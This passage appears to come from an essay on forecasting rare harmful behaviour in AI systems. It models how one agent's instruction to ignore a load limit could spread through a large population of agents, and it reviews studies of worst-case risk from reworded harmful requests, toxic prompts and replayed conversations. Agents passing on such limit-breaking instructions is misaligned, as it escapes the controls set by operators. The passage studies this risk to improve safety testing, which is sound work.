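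The assumption that inputs stay the same fails in a population of agents even if the users never change, because much of what each agent reads comes from other agents. Suppose an agent reading ordinary messages has a one in a million chance of telling others to ignore the load limit, but an agent that reads that instruction has a 10 per cent chance of passing it on.

The designer's 100 runs, each with eight agents and 100 rounds, involve 80,000 decisions in total, so there is a 92 per cent chance that no such message appears. If one did, only seven other agents could read it, and they would produce 0.7 new messages on average, so it would usually die out. A system of 10,000 agents makes a million decisions in 100 rounds and has a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one such message spontaneously. If 20 agents read each message, they produce two more on average, each of which can lead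 to another two, so the instruction can spread through the population.

A forecast based on ordinary messages would predict about one bad message in that run, but there could be thousands. The test set contained no messages from a misbehaving agent, and the failures are no longer independent. To find the danger, the designer would have to show the bad message to individual agents and measure how often they pass it on.

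Later studies have tested the method on single models, with mixed results. Angell and colleagues used 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests and found that 30 per cent of these queries gave a good forecast of the worst-case risk in the other 70 per cent. This was an easy test, because the second set was only 2.3 times as large and the random split put rewordings of nearly every request in both sets. Rewording alone changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the probability rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. Even without interaction between agents, a small change in an input can therefore matter more than a large increase in the number of inputs.

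Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found worse results on real prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic. For all eleven models they tried, the method underestimated the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. They show that the forecast can be far too low when the test set happens to lack a rare but risky kind of input. In one of their experiments, 0.32 per cent of inputs were of this kind, so a test set of 44 prompts had an 87 per cent chance of containing none, while a later set of 891 had a 94 per cent chance of containing at least one.

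However, the forecasts don't always err in the same direction. On a broader set of flagged prompts, forecasts for the model Qwen3-0.6B were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000. A designer therefore can't correct the method by adding a standard safety margin.

When Schwarzer and Niekum made the test inputs systematically milder than later ones, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They propose training the model itself so that its worst cases fall on the forecast line. This reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial tasks. It also worked with the milder test inputs as long as the training included samples of the later inputs, but no such samples exist for a population of 10,000 agents that has never run.

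OpenAI has tried to make test inputs more realistic by replaying real conversations with a new model before its release. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), this gave better estimates in 6 of 9 categories of disallowed content than a set of deliberately difficult prompts did. Replay also beat the assumption that a problem's rate would stay the same in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that the approach is less informative for rarer events.

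Replayed conversations also contain the old model's earlier replies rather than the new model's, and the OpenAI study treats this mismatch as a separate source of error. This error would be much larger for the designer, because a recording of eight agents contains none of the messages that 10,000 would send, and a recorded agent can't react to anything a new agent does.

The designer can still use Jones and colleagues' method by scoring whole runs instead of single queries. Peak demand would be a suitable score, and it would include the effects of interaction among the eight agents. From 1,000 runs, the designer could forecast the highest peak among 100,000, the number that 1,250 separate groups would produce in 80 days if each did one run a day. If the model takes little enough compute, researchers could do all 100,000 runs and check the forecast, then repeat the exercise with groups of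 80 to see whether the method works as well when more agents interact.
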